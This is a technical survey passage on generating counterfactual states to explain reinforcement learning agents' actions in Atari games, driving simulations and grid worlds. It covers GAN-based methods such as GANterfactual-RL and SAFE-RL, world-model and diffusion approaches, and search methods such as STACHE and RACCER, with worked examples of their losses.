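The paper's Ms. Pacman agents have five actions (do nothing, up, down, left and right), so every state belongs to one of five domains. To answer "why not right?", the generator translates the query state into the "right" domain. In one example, Pacman does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner. A ghost is nearby, and a viewer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding it or has failed to recognise the shortest path. In the translated frame, the ghost is gone and the agent goes right, which suggests it was avoiding the ghost.

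The argument for treating actions as domains is that an action sums up many lower-level features of the screen, much as "zebra" sums up stripes and a certain kind of mane. The comparison is loose because the states in which an agent goes right may have nothing visible in common, whereas all zebras have stripes. The agent may be chasing a pill in one state, fleeing a ghost in another, and in a corridor that only leads right in a third. The generator only has to produce a frame that belongs in the "right" domain, and the losses determine which of the possible reasons for going right appears in the frame.

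If each translator handled one pair of domains in one direction, five actions would require 20 translators, and the six actions of Space Invaders would require 30. StarGAN (Choi et al., 2018) uses a single generator $G(s, a')$ that takes the target domain as an extra input. Huber and colleagues kept its architecture and nearly all of its settings, which had been tuned on photographs of celebrities' faces. They dropped the step that mirrors some of the training images because a mirrored Atari frame, unlike a mirrored face, is often impossible or would lead the agent to choose a different action.

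### What the three losses enforce

The StarGAN discriminator has two outputs. $D_{src}(s)$ scores how real the frame $s$ looks, and $D_{cls}(a \mid s)$ estimates the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in that frame.

The adversarial loss uses the first output:

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_s[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\bigl[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat s} D_{src}(\hat s) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\bigr]$$

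The discriminator learns to make this quantity large by giving real frames high scores and generated frames low ones. The generator learns to make it small, which it can only do by drawing frames that score higher. The last term, the gradient penalty, stops the discriminator from widening the gap between the two averages without limit just by multiplying all its scores by a larger number. It keeps the slope of the score near 1 at points $\hat s$ between real and generated frames. The gap in scores then reflects how far the generated frames are from real ones, and the generator always has a direction in which to improve.

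The classification loss has one version for real frames and another for generated frames:

$$L^{a}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)], \qquad L^{a'}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))]$$

The left-hand version trains the discriminator to predict which action the agent took in a recorded frame. The right-hand version trains the generator to produce frames for which the discriminator predicts the target action. If the discriminator gives the target action a probability of 0.2, the generator's loss is about 1.6, and at 0.9 it is about 0.1. CSE does not include this action-prediction term in its loss.

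The reconstruction loss is meant to keep the rest of the scene in place:

$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1\bigr]$$

The generator translates a frame into the target domain and back, and the loss measures how far the result is from the original. If the first translation scrambles the maze or loses half the pills, the second lacks the information to restore them.

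The two networks minimise

$$L_D = -L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls} L^{a}_{cls}, \qquad L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls} L^{a'}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec} L_{rec}$$

with $\lambda_{cls} = 1$ and $\lambda_{rec} = \lambda_{gp} = 10$.

None of these terms directly compares the query state with the counterfactual state. The reconstruction loss only requires that the generator can undo the change, not that the change is small. In principle, a generator could move every ghost by a fixed amount and then move them all back when reconstructing the query state. The loss would be zero, provided the altered frame still looked like the game.

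The condition also discourages one of the most useful edits, removing an object. Suppose the generator erases a ghost that could have been in any of ten places. On the way back, it receives a frame without a ghost and has to put the ghost where it was. If the ghost counts as one unit of brightness, the absolute error that this loss uses is 1 for leaving the ghost out and 1.8 on average for guessing a place, so even the better option is penalized every time. The generator can avoid the penalty by leaving a trace of the ghost too faint for a person to notice, or by moving the ghost instead of erasing it. The discriminator discourages faint traces if it can detect them. The Pacman example shows that removals do happen despite the penalty.

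### A classifier that imitates the agent

Training uses the agent's choices only as labels on recorded frames, and $D_{cls}$ learns to reproduce these labels. Training the generator therefore requires a record of states and actions, but not the agent's weights, its internal vector $z$ or its action probabilities. Huber and colleagues used the same procedure on agents trained with three learning algorithms, including DQN.

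$D_{cls}$ only imitates the agent, and it can be wrong about the agent's action on real frames, especially in rare situations. It is more likely to be wrong on generated frames, because its own loss uses only real ones. The generator is trained to raise $D_{cls}$'s output for the target action on generated frames, so it can learn changes that affect $D_{cls}$'s prediction but not the agent's choice. In Huber and colleagues' tests, the agent took the target action on 46% to 70% of the generated states. That is well above CSE's rate, but the other 30% to 54% were not valid counterfactuals because the agent chose a different action.

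The obvious fix is to add a loss computed by running the explained model on each generated image, as GAN methods for image classifiers often do. Huber and colleagues point out that such additions often limit a method to one type of model.

### Cleaning the dataset

Since the labels carry everything the generator will learn about the agent, the dataset matters more here than it does for CSE. Huber and colleagues build it in five steps:

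1. The trained agent plays and, as in CSE, makes a random move with probability 0.2 on each step (an $\epsilon$-greedy policy with $\epsilon = 0.2$).
2. The researchers store each state with the action the agent took there, and discard it if the move was random.
3. They delete duplicates.
4. They balance the actions by discarding states from the common ones until each action has a similar number.
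5. They split the rest into training and test sets.

The second step keeps the labels accurate. If a random draw gave a frame the label "left", $D_{cls}$ would learn something false about the agent. Frames reached through random moves stay in the data as long as the agent chose the next move itself. CSE doesn't need this step because it stores the agent's probabilities rather than the move that followed.

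Balancing the training frames across actions matters most for rare actions. If an agent goes right in 60% of its frames and up in 2%, a classifier that never predicts "up" makes that mistake in only 2% of frames, and a generator trained against it learns little about how to produce a frame for "up".

Cleaning can remove most of the data. Huber and colleagues collected 400,000 states per agent, aiming to keep about 200,000, the number of images that suits StarGAN's settings. Cleaning left 230,450 and 277,045 states for two Pacman agents, but only 40,580, or about 8,100 per action, for a third agent that was rewarded only for staying alive. That agent survives around nine times as long as the other two and probably spends much of that time in the same few situations. For Space Invaders, the researchers kept the duplicates within the training data and the imbalance between actions, to stay close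 to CSE's conditions. When they skipped the cleaning for one Pacman agent, the generated states changed its action less often.

They also crop the score and the life counter out of the pictures, so that people in their study can't see which agent does better. The crop also prevents the generator from editing the score, which CSE did in one Pong example that Samadi and colleagues later published. Atari games draw some objects only on some frames, so they correct for this flicker. Otherwise a ghost might be missing from a picture by accident.

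### SAFE-RL puts the agent back into the training

In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) keep the idea of translating between actions but change nearly everything else. They built on *SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023), a method for single images from driving systems. They tested the new version on Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, and on simulations of driving on a motorway and a roundabout. In both simulations, the agent steers one car among others and can change lane to the left or right, stay as it is, accelerate or slow down.

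They criticize the two earlier methods for giving the generator no guidance on where on the screen to look for a change. SAFE-RL supplies a saliency map $m$, a grid with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Eigen-CAM, which Muhammad and Yeasin published in 2020, computes the map from the activations in the agent's convolutional layers. It keeps their first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in those activations. The map therefore marks the regions to which the agent's network responds strongly overall, whichever action the agent chose, so a marked region may not have influenced this particular decision.

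The generator also has a different design, which comes from a network called AttentionGAN. StarGAN's generator redraws the entire frame, so even a stretch of empty road can come out slightly different. SAFE-RL's generator produces new content, $C$, and an attention mask, $T$, with values between 0 and 1, and combines them with the original:

$$s' = T \odot C + (1 - T) \odot s$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask $T$ is 0, the generator copies the original pixel, and where $T$ is 1, it replaces that pixel with new content. The mask is different from the map $m$, which marks where the agent's network responds. The generator receives $m$ as an input and also outputs a map $m'$ for the new state.

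Five losses train the generator. Each is an average over the training examples:

| Loss | Formula | What makes it large | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | $-D(s')$ | a state that looks generated | 1 |
| Classification | $-\log \pi(a' \mid s')$ | an agent unlikely to take the target action | 1 |
| Reconstruction | $\lVert (s,m) - G(G(s,m,a'),a) \rVert_1$ | a change that the generator can't undo | 10 |
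| Fuse | $\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1$ | changes outside the salient regions | 1 |
| Saliency prediction | $\lVert m' - M(s') \rVert_1$ | a wrong map for the new state | 1 |

The classification loss has the same form as in GANterfactual-RL, with the agent $\pi$ in place of $D_{cls}$. The agent's weights stay frozen, and the gradient passes through the agent back to the generator. The discriminator only has to tell real states from generated ones, and Samadi and colleagues report that their networks have 43% fewer parameters than SAFE's. However, their method needs access to the agent's weights, both for this gradient and for Eigen-CAM, and they call such an agent a "grey box".

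Running the agent removes the mismatch between the agent and a network that imitates it, but it brings back the danger of adversarial patterns, because the generator now follows the agent's own gradient. GANterfactual-RL's generator follows the gradient of a different network, so a pattern that exploits that network's quirks may well fail on the agent. In both methods, the discriminator and the reconstruction loss discourage meaningless patterns but don't rule them out. When SAFE-RL's states change the action more often than those of other methods, adversarial patterns could account for part of the difference. A person would have to look at the changes to find out.

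The fuse loss discourages changes outside the salient regions. Altering a pixel by 0.5 adds 0.05 to the loss where the saliency map's value is 0.9, and 0.45 where it is 0.1. This keeps the generator from repainting the background, and in the motorway tests it was the term that made the changes sparser. It also penalizes some good counterfactuals. The map describes the query state, so an empty patch of road may have a low value because nothing is there yet. If the agent would slow down for a car in that patch, drawing the car adds to the loss. The generator still adds cars in some cases. For example, SAFE-RL put another car in front of one agent to make it change to the right lane.

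SAFE's generator copied the input saliency map into both its attention mask and the map it produced for the new state. SAFE-RL corrects this with a saliency-prediction loss, which compares the generator's map $m'$ with $M(s')$, the map Eigen-CAM computes for the new state. The generator needs a good $m'$ because it takes the counterfactual state and its map as inputs when it reconstructs the original state.

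It is somewhat uncertain whether the reconstruction loss belongs in the table. Samadi and colleagues define it, explain that it penalises excessive artefacts and give it a weight of 10, but they leave it out of the generator's objective. The omission is most likely a misprint. They say that SAFE-RL behaves much like GANterfactual-RL when the weights of the fuse and saliency-prediction losses are zero, which would be surprising without the reconstruction loss, the term with the largest weight in GANterfactual-RL. Two signs in the formulas also look wrong. As printed, the discriminator's loss falls as the gradient penalty rises, and the generator's loss falls as its frames look more artificial, the opposite of what the text describes. Anyone rebuilding the method can check the formulas against the public code, *SAFE_RL*, which also contains versions of the two earlier methods.

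For a motorway agent that had chosen to accelerate, Samadi and colleagues show a counterfactual state for every other action. For "left", the generator blocks the lanes ahead and to the right. For "right", it blocks the lanes ahead and to the left. For "slower", it surrounds the car on all sides. A viewer can infer a sensible driving policy from these pictures, but they are single examples chosen for publication, and the paper includes no user study.

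### One frame or four

The agents in both papers take four frames as input, so a generator's output has to fill all four places. Huber and colleagues wanted frames like those people see while playing. They train on colour images of only the newest frame, which generally influences the agent most. To test a generated frame on the agent, they make four copies and convert them to the agent's usual format.

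Nothing moves across four identical frames. Suppose an agent in Space Invaders dodges bullets that fall towards its ship and ignores the ones it has fired itself. It can tell them apart during play because a falling bullet is lower in each successive frame and a rising one is higher. The agent almost never sees a motionless bullet in the game, so its response to one is weak evidence of what it would do when the bullet is falling.

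During training, $D_{cls}$ receives a single frame, labeled with the action that the agent chose after seeing four. Suppose that among the recorded frames with a bullet in a certain place, the bullet is falling in half (the agent dodges) and rising in the other half (the agent stays). $D_{cls}$ can then do no better than give each action a probability of 0.5. Samadi and colleagues object that the method risks misleading labels, but the labels correctly record what the agent did. The problem is that the single frame lacks the information that would explain them.

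The generator then can't show the most natural counterfactual. If the agent dodges because the bullet is falling, the smallest change that would make it stay may be the same bullet in the same place, flying upwards. A single picture can't show which way the bullet is moving, so the generator has to remove or move the bullet, and the viewer learns that its position matters but nothing about its direction.

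The copying also makes testing less reliable. Copying a real, unaltered frame four times may be enough to change what the agent does, so a generated frame can appear to succeed or fail because of the copying rather than the edit. An easy control would be to copy the query frame four times and check that the agent still chooses its original action. This is probably less of a problem in Ms. Pacman than in Pong or Space Invaders, because its walls and pills stay where they are and give the agent much of the information it needs.

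SAFE-RL generates all four grey frames that the agent receives, plus a colour version of the newest frame for people to view. The generator can draw a bullet at a different height in each frame, and can reverse the bullet's direction by reversing the order of the heights. The discriminator receives the four frames together, so it can learn to penalise a bullet that moves erratically between frames. In one Pong example, an agent that had chosen "down" moves up after the generator places a new ball closer to its paddle. Arrows in the figure show the ball's path over the four frames.

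None of SAFE-RL's losses directly tests motion, however, so consistency between the frames depends on what the discriminator picks up. All four frames share one saliency map, although a moving bullet occupies different pixels in each, so the generator can redraw the bullet at low loss only if the map covers its whole track. The colour picture is a separate output that none of the losses compares directly with the newest grey frame, so a person could in principle see something slightly different from what the agent received. A viewer who sees only the newest frame also misses any change that consists of motion alone. Using four frames also increases the number of values to generate, to 28,224 grey values for an Atari stack at SAFE-RL's resolution and over 800,000 for a roundabout stack. Samadi and colleagues could not get CSE's networks to converge on the roundabout.

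### World models and diffusion models

Some agents already contain a network that can draw frames. A world model predicts the state that will follow a given state and action, and an agent such as DreamerV3 learns its policy largely from these predictions, which saves it steps in the real environment. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, use one to generate counterfactual states. To DreamerV3's forward model, which estimates $\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, they add a reverse world model that estimates

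$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

that is, which state came before, given the state that followed and the action in between. When a user names a target action $a'$, the forward model predicts the state to which $a'$ would have led. The reverse model then works back from there to a state in which, the researchers argue, the agent would have preferred $a'$. A decoder turns the result into a picture. The reverse model trains alongside the forward one on the same recorded sequences, with the order reversed and the rewards removed.

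They tested this in a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where the agent has to make coffee in a kitchen by following an invented recipe. They deliberately trained each agent on a single fixed layout so that it couldn't handle any other. Then they made the agent fail by moving, blocking or removing an object, and generated images of what it would have needed to see to succeed.

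The pictures helped people identify what had changed, but the method does not guarantee a counterfactual state as defined. Neither model includes the condition $\pi(s') = a'$, and Singh and colleagues report no test of whether the policy chooses $a'$ in the generated states. Nothing keeps the new state close to the query state either. The forward model starts from the query state and applies $a'$, so the query state is itself a correct prediction of the preceding state, and a perfect reverse model would often return it unchanged. The pictures probably differ from the query state because the reverse model was trained only on the original layout and draws what usually preceded such a moment there. Singh and colleagues similarly note that its predictions come from the distribution on which the agent trained. A picture of the usual surroundings is a useful explanation when an agent fails because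 its surroundings have changed, but it is less clear what the picture would show for an agent that is working normally and simply chose left over right.

Diffusion models, another common way to generate images, start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. Researchers already use them to make counterfactual images in computer vision, for example in *MaskDiME* (2026) and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). No one seems to have used them yet to edit an agent's input frames until its policy chooses another action.

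The closest related work in reinforcement learning is *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026), which uses diffusion for the reverse problem of predicting what would have happened in a recorded step if the agent had acted differently. Its world model generates the next frame from the current frame, the action and random noise. Kim and colleagues run the model backwards on the recorded step to recover the noise that would have produced it. Then they run it forwards with the same noise and a different action, such as jumping instead of standing still. Because the noise is the same, whatever the action doesn't affect should match the recording. They use the resulting frames to train agents, by separating the effect of an action from luck, rather than to explain the agents' behaviour.

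The technique resembles CSE, with the recovered noise in place of the action-invariant code $E(s)$ and the action in place of the probabilities. One could build a counterfactual state generator from it by training a diffusion model to draw frames given the action the agent chose in them, recovering the noise for the query state, and redrawing the frame with the target action $a'$. Like CSE, this generator would need a check that the agent chooses $a'$ in the redrawn frame.

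### States that are not pictures

The same losses work for any numerical state. In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues published a version of GANterfactual-RL for lists of features as part of EARL, their Python library of four counterfactual methods. They applied it to the simulated bike-sharing network, where a state has 38 features, including the bikes and capacity at each station, the weather, the type of day and recent shortages. A generator with three layers of 128 units and a discriminator with two layers of 256 replace StarGAN's image networks. The new networks train on 500,000 recorded states and, as with images, need no access to the simulator.

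Leaving out pictures removes the blur and the problem of the repeated frame, but it makes it harder to treat actions as domains. Each action combines two of the five stations with one of ten amounts, which gives 250 combinations and an average of only 2,000 recorded states for each.

The discriminator is still the only part of the method that discourages impossible states. For the bike network, people can write down the rules: a station can't hold, lend out, or be short of more bikes than its capacity. The generator broke at least one of these rules in some of its states, even though it had only 38 numbers to get right. Gajcin and colleagues advise users to filter its output, which is easy for a bike station because each rule is a single comparison, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for the pixels of Space Invaders.

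## How can a counterfactual state be found by search?

A search runs the agent on candidate states and, among those where the agent chooses a different action, returns the one closest to the original state. CSE and GANterfactual-RL often produce states that leave the action unchanged, but a search can reject these. The harder problem is finding good candidates, which can come from recordings of the agent's play, edits to the variables that describe the game, or moves played in the game.

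### Looking up a recorded state

Olson and colleagues needed a baseline for CSE that showed only real game screens. They let the agent play Space Invaders for 25 million steps, with random moves mixed in. For each step $i$ they stored the state $s_i$, the agent's internal vector $z_i$ of 256 numbers and the action $a_i$ taken. To explain a query state with internal vector $z$, they looked for the stored step that solves

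$$\min_i \; \lVert z_i - z \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i = a'$$

and showed the state from that step as the counterfactual state.

The search requires no training beyond the agent's own. The stored vectors total 25 million × 256 = 6.4 billion numbers, about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a single pass through them finds the exact nearest neighbour. The retrieved screen has no blur or second submarine, because the game rendered it. The frames before it are also real, so the explanation preserves motion from the recording, such as a falling bullet.

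Even so, the recording sometimes contains nothing close to the query state, because the game has so many possible situations. Space Invaders starts with six columns of six enemies. Even if the agent always hits the lowest enemy in a column, each column can have zero to six enemies left, which gives 7⁶ = 117,649 formations. With 100 ship positions, there are nearly 12 million combinations, not counting bullets, damaged barriers and how far the formation has descended. Some of the screens that Olson and colleagues retrieved had an extra enemy on the opposite side from the ship. Others had many more or many fewer enemies than the query state, or came from after a restart of the game. The researchers doubt that anyone could record enough play to cover arbitrary states of a complex game.

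The distance also compares situations as the agent's network encodes them, which can differ from what a person sees. For one study, Olson and colleagues trained an agent that could not see its own ship because they masked that part of the screen. The ship's position can't affect this agent's $z$, so the lookup doesn't favor screens with the ship in the same place. In one of their examples, the ship has moved between the two screens, which suggests to a viewer that the ship's position affects the agent's decisions.

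Random moves in the recording can cause another error. If they are as frequent as in CSE's training data, where their probability is 0.2, and there are six actions, about one recorded move in six differs from the agent's own choice. Suppose a stored state is almost identical to the query state, but the random move there happened to be $a'$. The lookup would return this state as a very close counterfactual, although the agent would have chosen $a$. Nearest-neighbour search is especially likely to return such states because they tend to be closer to the query than genuine counterfactuals. Olson and colleagues mention no safeguard against this, but a simple one is to apply the agent's last layer to each stored $z_i$ and use the highest-scoring action.

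The study also let the lookup choose the target action, by taking the nearest stored state with any action other than $a$. This gave the closest screens available, but a person who asks about one particular action would often have to accept a more distant screen.

### Editing the variables of the game

In many games, a short list of variables describes the state completely, such as the ship's position, which enemies are alive and where the bullets are. Someone with access to this list can change an entry, run the agent on the result and see what it does. In 2021, Druce and colleagues used such edits to show people how well an agent would play in situations similar to the current one. But the programmer decides in advance which changes to try, and may miss the smallest one that matters. On the dragon board, a programmer who tries removing the wall may not think of turning it into a tree.

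Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, replace the hand-written list with an exhaustive search. The user describes the state as a tuple of variables and marks each as numerical, like a row number, or categorical, like a colour. The distance between two states is

$$d(s, s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \; + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

so a numerical variable adds the size of its change, and a categorical one adds 1 if it changes at all.

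On the dragon board, removing the wall gives a state at distance 1, as does turning it into a tree. Moving the agent from column 2, row 3 to the cell above the dragon (column 4, row 2) gives a distance of 2 + 1 = 3. If the user had described the agent's position as a single categorical variable with 25 values, the same move would give a distance of 1. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that different descriptions give different distances, so the choice of variables is part of the explanation.

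Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. Starting from the query state $s_0$, the algorithm runs a breadth-first search, which means that it finishes all states at distance 1 before it goes on to distance 2, and so on:

1. Take the next state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
2. If the action is the same as in $s_0$, add the state to the "robustness region" and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
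3. If the action is different, save the state as a counterfactual and don't expand it.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

The robustness region therefore contains every state that one can reach from $s_0$ through single changes without ever changing the agent's action. It excludes states with the same action that one can reach only by passing through states with different actions. The region shows how stable the decision is, and the nearest saved counterfactuals show what would change it.

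These counterfactuals are exactly minimal because the search visits nearer states first. Suppose the nearest state with a different action is at distance 3. Three single changes lead there from $s_0$, passing through states at distances 1 and 2. Both of these states must have the original action, since otherwise they would be nearer counterfactuals. The search therefore expands both and reaches the state at distance 3 before any state farther away. This argument assumes that the states on the way exist in the description, which is true when every combination of values is allowed. If the user has excluded some combinations, the search may need a detour and may no longer visit states in order of distance.

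STACHE looks for a state where the agent takes any other action, so the user can't name a target action. On the dragon board, where the agent chose UP, removing the wall gives a minimal counterfactual in which the agent chooses SHOOT. Moving the agent one row higher also gives a state at distance 1, but there the agent chooses RIGHT, which does little to answer "why not SHOOT?" To find the nearest state for a chosen action, the search would also have to expand states with other actions, because the path to the target state may pass through them. The result would still be exact, but the search would visit more states.

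The search takes longer the more states it visits, because it must query the policy once and list the neighbours for each one. Mapping a full robustness region can take very long when the region is large. Elashkin and Grumberg therefore offer a variant, STACHE-CUTOFF, that stops after checking every state at the distance where the first counterfactual appears. It still finds all minimal counterfactuals, but maps only part of the region. Even so, the number of states to check rises steeply with distance. If the only possible edit were removing one of the 36 enemies in Space Invaders, there would be 36 states at distance 1, 630 at distance 2, 7,140 at distance 3 and 58,905 at distance 4.

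Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on two small worlds. In Taxi-v3, a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger at one of four marked stops (R, G, Y and B) and drives to another. The taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination give 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. Elashkin and Grumberg compared versions of a DQN agent from different points in its training.

| Query state | Training | Action | States in the robustness region |
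|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and passenger both at R, destination Y | none | NORTH, into a wall | 9 |
| | half | PICKUP | 3 |
| | full | PICKUP | 3 |
| Empty taxi near R, passenger at Y, destination G | half | NORTH, the wrong way | 1 |
| | full | SOUTH | 125 |

For the trained agents, the region around PICKUP contains only changes of destination, which shouldn't affect whether to pick someone up. Moving the taxi one row or putting the passenger at another stop makes the agent drive instead. The region around SOUTH contains 125 states, a quarter of the total. There the agent keeps driving south for many combinations of passenger and destination, as long as the taxi is in the upper part of the grid. With half the training, each of the ten possible single changes to the SOUTH state led to a different action.

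The size of a region is hard to interpret on its own. A region of three states is a good sign for PICKUP, because that action is right in only a few situations, but in the second example a region of one state accompanies a clear mistake. To judge whether a small region is a good sign, a person has to know which variables should matter for the action.

The first example also suggests that the search can return states that don't come up in play. Only three of the four possible destinations are in the region, so the state with the fourth must be a minimal counterfactual. It is probably the one in which the passenger is already waiting at the destination, a situation the agent never had to learn about. Elashkin and Grumberg say that their states need not be reachable, and consider this useful for probing the policy.

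In the other world, an empty six-by-six MiniGrid room, the agent has to reach a goal square. In one state where it moves forward, the region has 16 states that form a corridor towards the goal. In another such state, the region has only 2 states, and the agent turns right instead if it starts one cell higher. Elashkin and Grumberg call this second decision brittle. That may be too strong, because in an empty room several routes to the goal can be nearly as short as the shortest one, and they don't measure whether the changed action makes the agent do worse. They discuss only a few states they chose from each world, so the results illustrate the method more than they test it.

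### Searching through a simpler copy of the agent

STACHE queries the policy on lists of variables, while an Atari agent receives pixels. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, bridge the gap by training a second network that makes the same decisions from a list. They call the original agent the teacher and the copy the student. The method has four steps:

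1. Train the teacher on images as usual.
2. Train the student to imitate the teacher's outputs. Whenever the teacher receives an image, the student receives the matching list of objects.
3. Search for a counterfactual list by gradient descent on the student's input.
4. Draw the new list as an image, give it to the teacher and check its action.

They tested this on Pong and on the motorway and roundabout simulations that they later used for SAFE-RL. For driving, the list contains the vehicles' positions and velocities. For Pong, it contains the positions of the paddles and the ball, and the student's input is 16 numbers in all. The student is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

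In the second step, called policy distillation, the student learns more than the teacher's final choice, because it sees the teacher's values for all actions. Samadi and colleagues compared three losses, among them the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L_{KL} = \sum_i \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{v_i^T}{\tau}\right) \ln \frac{\text{softmax}(v_i^T/\tau)}{\text{softmax}(v_i^S)}$$

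Here $v_i^T$ and $v_i^S$ are the teacher's and the student's action values for state $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences between action values affect the softmax probabilities. It was 0.01 for the DQN teachers, whose values for different actions can be very close. If two actions have values of 1.00 and 1.05, a softmax at temperature 1 makes them almost equally likely, while at 0.01 the higher-valued action is about 148 times as likely.

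In 24 of the 27 combinations of teacher, environment and loss, the student earned at least 80% of its teacher's score. The loss mattered greatly for the DQN agent in Pong, where the student earned 109% of the teacher's score with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 29% with the squared error. The average score is only indirect evidence that the student is a good copy, because two agents can earn the same score and still act differently in a particular state. The student that earned 109% evidently did not copy its teacher exactly.

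The third step uses the loss of Wachter and colleagues, with the student as the model and the Euclidean distance between the two lists. This method failed on pixels but is much more likely to work here, because changes too small to see can't add up to much over 16 inputs. The optimiser therefore has to make larger changes, and each one moves something a person would recognise, such as a car.

The fourth step is essential because the search stops close to the point where the student's action changes, and the teacher's action probably changes at a slightly different point. Samadi and colleagues accept a candidate only if the teacher's action changes to match the student's. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on reaching the desired output, pushes candidates farther past the student's switching point, so more of them pass the check, but the changes to the state get bigger.

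In one example, the agent had chosen to accelerate, and the method made it change to the left lane by moving the car in front closer. Drawing the picture from a list ensures that every car looks like a car and that Pong has one ball, but nothing in the loss keeps a car on the road or out of the space of another car. The guarantee of plausible states that Samadi and colleagues claim for their framework therefore covers the objects' appearance more than their positions.

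Samadi and colleagues also combined many counterfactuals into rules. For each counterfactual, they calculated the time to collision, or how long the agent's car would take to hit the vehicle to the left, ahead or to the right. They then fitted a decision tree that predicts the action from these times. One of the resulting rules has the agent move left if the time is below 10.48 on the left, 4.23 ahead and 3.5 on the right. Taken literally, this rule also applies when a collision on the left is imminent. They concede that such rules simplify the agent's behaviour considerably.

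### RACCER's three measures

Edited states can be close to the query state in their features and still be hard or impossible to reach in the game. RACCER searches only states that the game produces after the query state. It looks for a path, a sequence of actions $p = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that leads from the query state $s_0$ to a state $s'$ in which the agent chooses $a'$. The user sees both the path and the state. Gajcin and Dusparic call the result a "prefactual" explanation, which concerns the future, as in "if you increase your income, the bank will approve your loan".

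They rate a path on three measures:

$$R = n, \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} \text{softmax}\bigl(Q(s_{t-1}, \cdot)\bigr)[a_t], \qquad S = 1 - P\,[\pi(s') = a']$$

$R$ is the number of actions, which measures reachability. $F$ concerns policy fidelity. $Q(s_{t-1}, \cdot)$ is the agent's list of estimated returns in the state before action $a_t$. The softmax turns this list into probabilities, and the product is the probability that the agent would take the whole path. $S$ concerns stochastic certainty, the probability that the agent still chooses $a'$ at the end of the path when trees regrow and walls go up at random. Smaller values are better for all three. This makes the names confusing, because Gajcin and Dusparic call $F$ "fidelity" and $S$ "stochastic certainty", but both fall as these properties improve.

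They explain the purpose of $F$ with an agent that needs a red or a blue key to open a door. Someone asks why the agent isn't going to the door. A counterfactual state in which it holds the red key would be correct, because the agent would then go to the door. But if the agent always prefers the blue key, this explanation gives a wrong idea of how it behaves.

The search minimises a weighted sum of the three, with $R$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

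$$L = w_R R + w_F F + w_S S$$

### The loss on the dragon board

In the dragon example, someone asked why the agent chose UP instead of SHOOT. The agent would shoot on two altered boards. CHOP, which removes the wall, leads to one, and UP, RIGHT, RIGHT leads to the other.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Chopping a wall loses the agent 5 points, and the agent's estimates are exact, without discounting or regrowth. In the query state, UP and DOWN are worth 7 points each (10 for the dragon minus 3 for the moves). RIGHT and SHOOT are worth 6, because they waste a step, and LEFT and CHOP are worth 5. The softmax gives UP a probability of 0.33 and CHOP 0.045. The same calculation gives 0.42 and 0.45 for the two moves to the right, so the walk has a probability of 0.33 × 0.42 × 0.45 = 0.062. The length is divided by 20, the largest number of actions allowed. In ten replays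 of each, the agent shoots 9 times after chopping and 8 times after walking, because a new wall or tree sometimes gets in the way. All weights are 1.

| Path | $R$ (scaled) | Probability of the path | $F$ | $S$ | Loss $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOP | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.1 | 1.105 |
| UP, RIGHT, RIGHT | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.938 | 0.2 | 1.288 |

The loss is lower for the board without the wall. Yet this agent never chops a wall when it can walk round it for 3 points, as it is about to do here. $F$ should have ruled out chopping, but it hardly distinguishes the two paths. The softmax gives substantial probability to other actions even though the agent always takes its best one, and multiplying the probabilities penalises the walk again for its length.

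The result also depends on the size of the rewards. If all rewards were ten times as large, the agent would behave the same way, but the softmax would concentrate on the best actions. The walk would have a probability of about 0.5, because UP and DOWN are equally good, and CHOP would have a probability near 0. The losses would be 0.85 for walking and 1.15 for chopping, so the search would choose the other board. Anyone using RACCER on a DQN agent should therefore check what the softmax does to its estimates, or calculate $F$ from the actions the agent actually takes.

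### Signs in the formulas

Gajcin and Dusparic define $S$ in one equation as 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses $a'$, which is a quantity to minimise. Further on, in the 2023 version, they estimate it as

$$S = \frac{\text{number of replays in which the agent chooses } a'}{N}$$

which is a success rate. Someone who puts this into a loss to be minimised would reward paths that fail. In the version published in 2024, Gajcin and Dusparic write 1 minus this fraction, which resolves the contradiction.

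Both versions also list all three weights as −1, although they describe the search as minimising the loss $L$. With negative weights, minimising $L$ would favour long, unlikely and unreliable paths. The most natural explanation is that the program maximises $L$, which with these weights is the same as minimising the sum of the three measures. The tree search's rule of picking the action with the highest value also fits this explanation.

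### The tree search

The number of paths grows quickly with their length. Six actions give 6 paths of one action, 36 of two, 216 of three and 1,296 of four. RACCER uses a heuristic tree search to spend its effort on the promising ones. The query state is the root of the tree, each edge is an action and each node is a state. The search repeats the following steps 300 times:

1. Start at the root and walk down the tree, choosing an action at each node, until arriving at a node that the search has not expanded yet.
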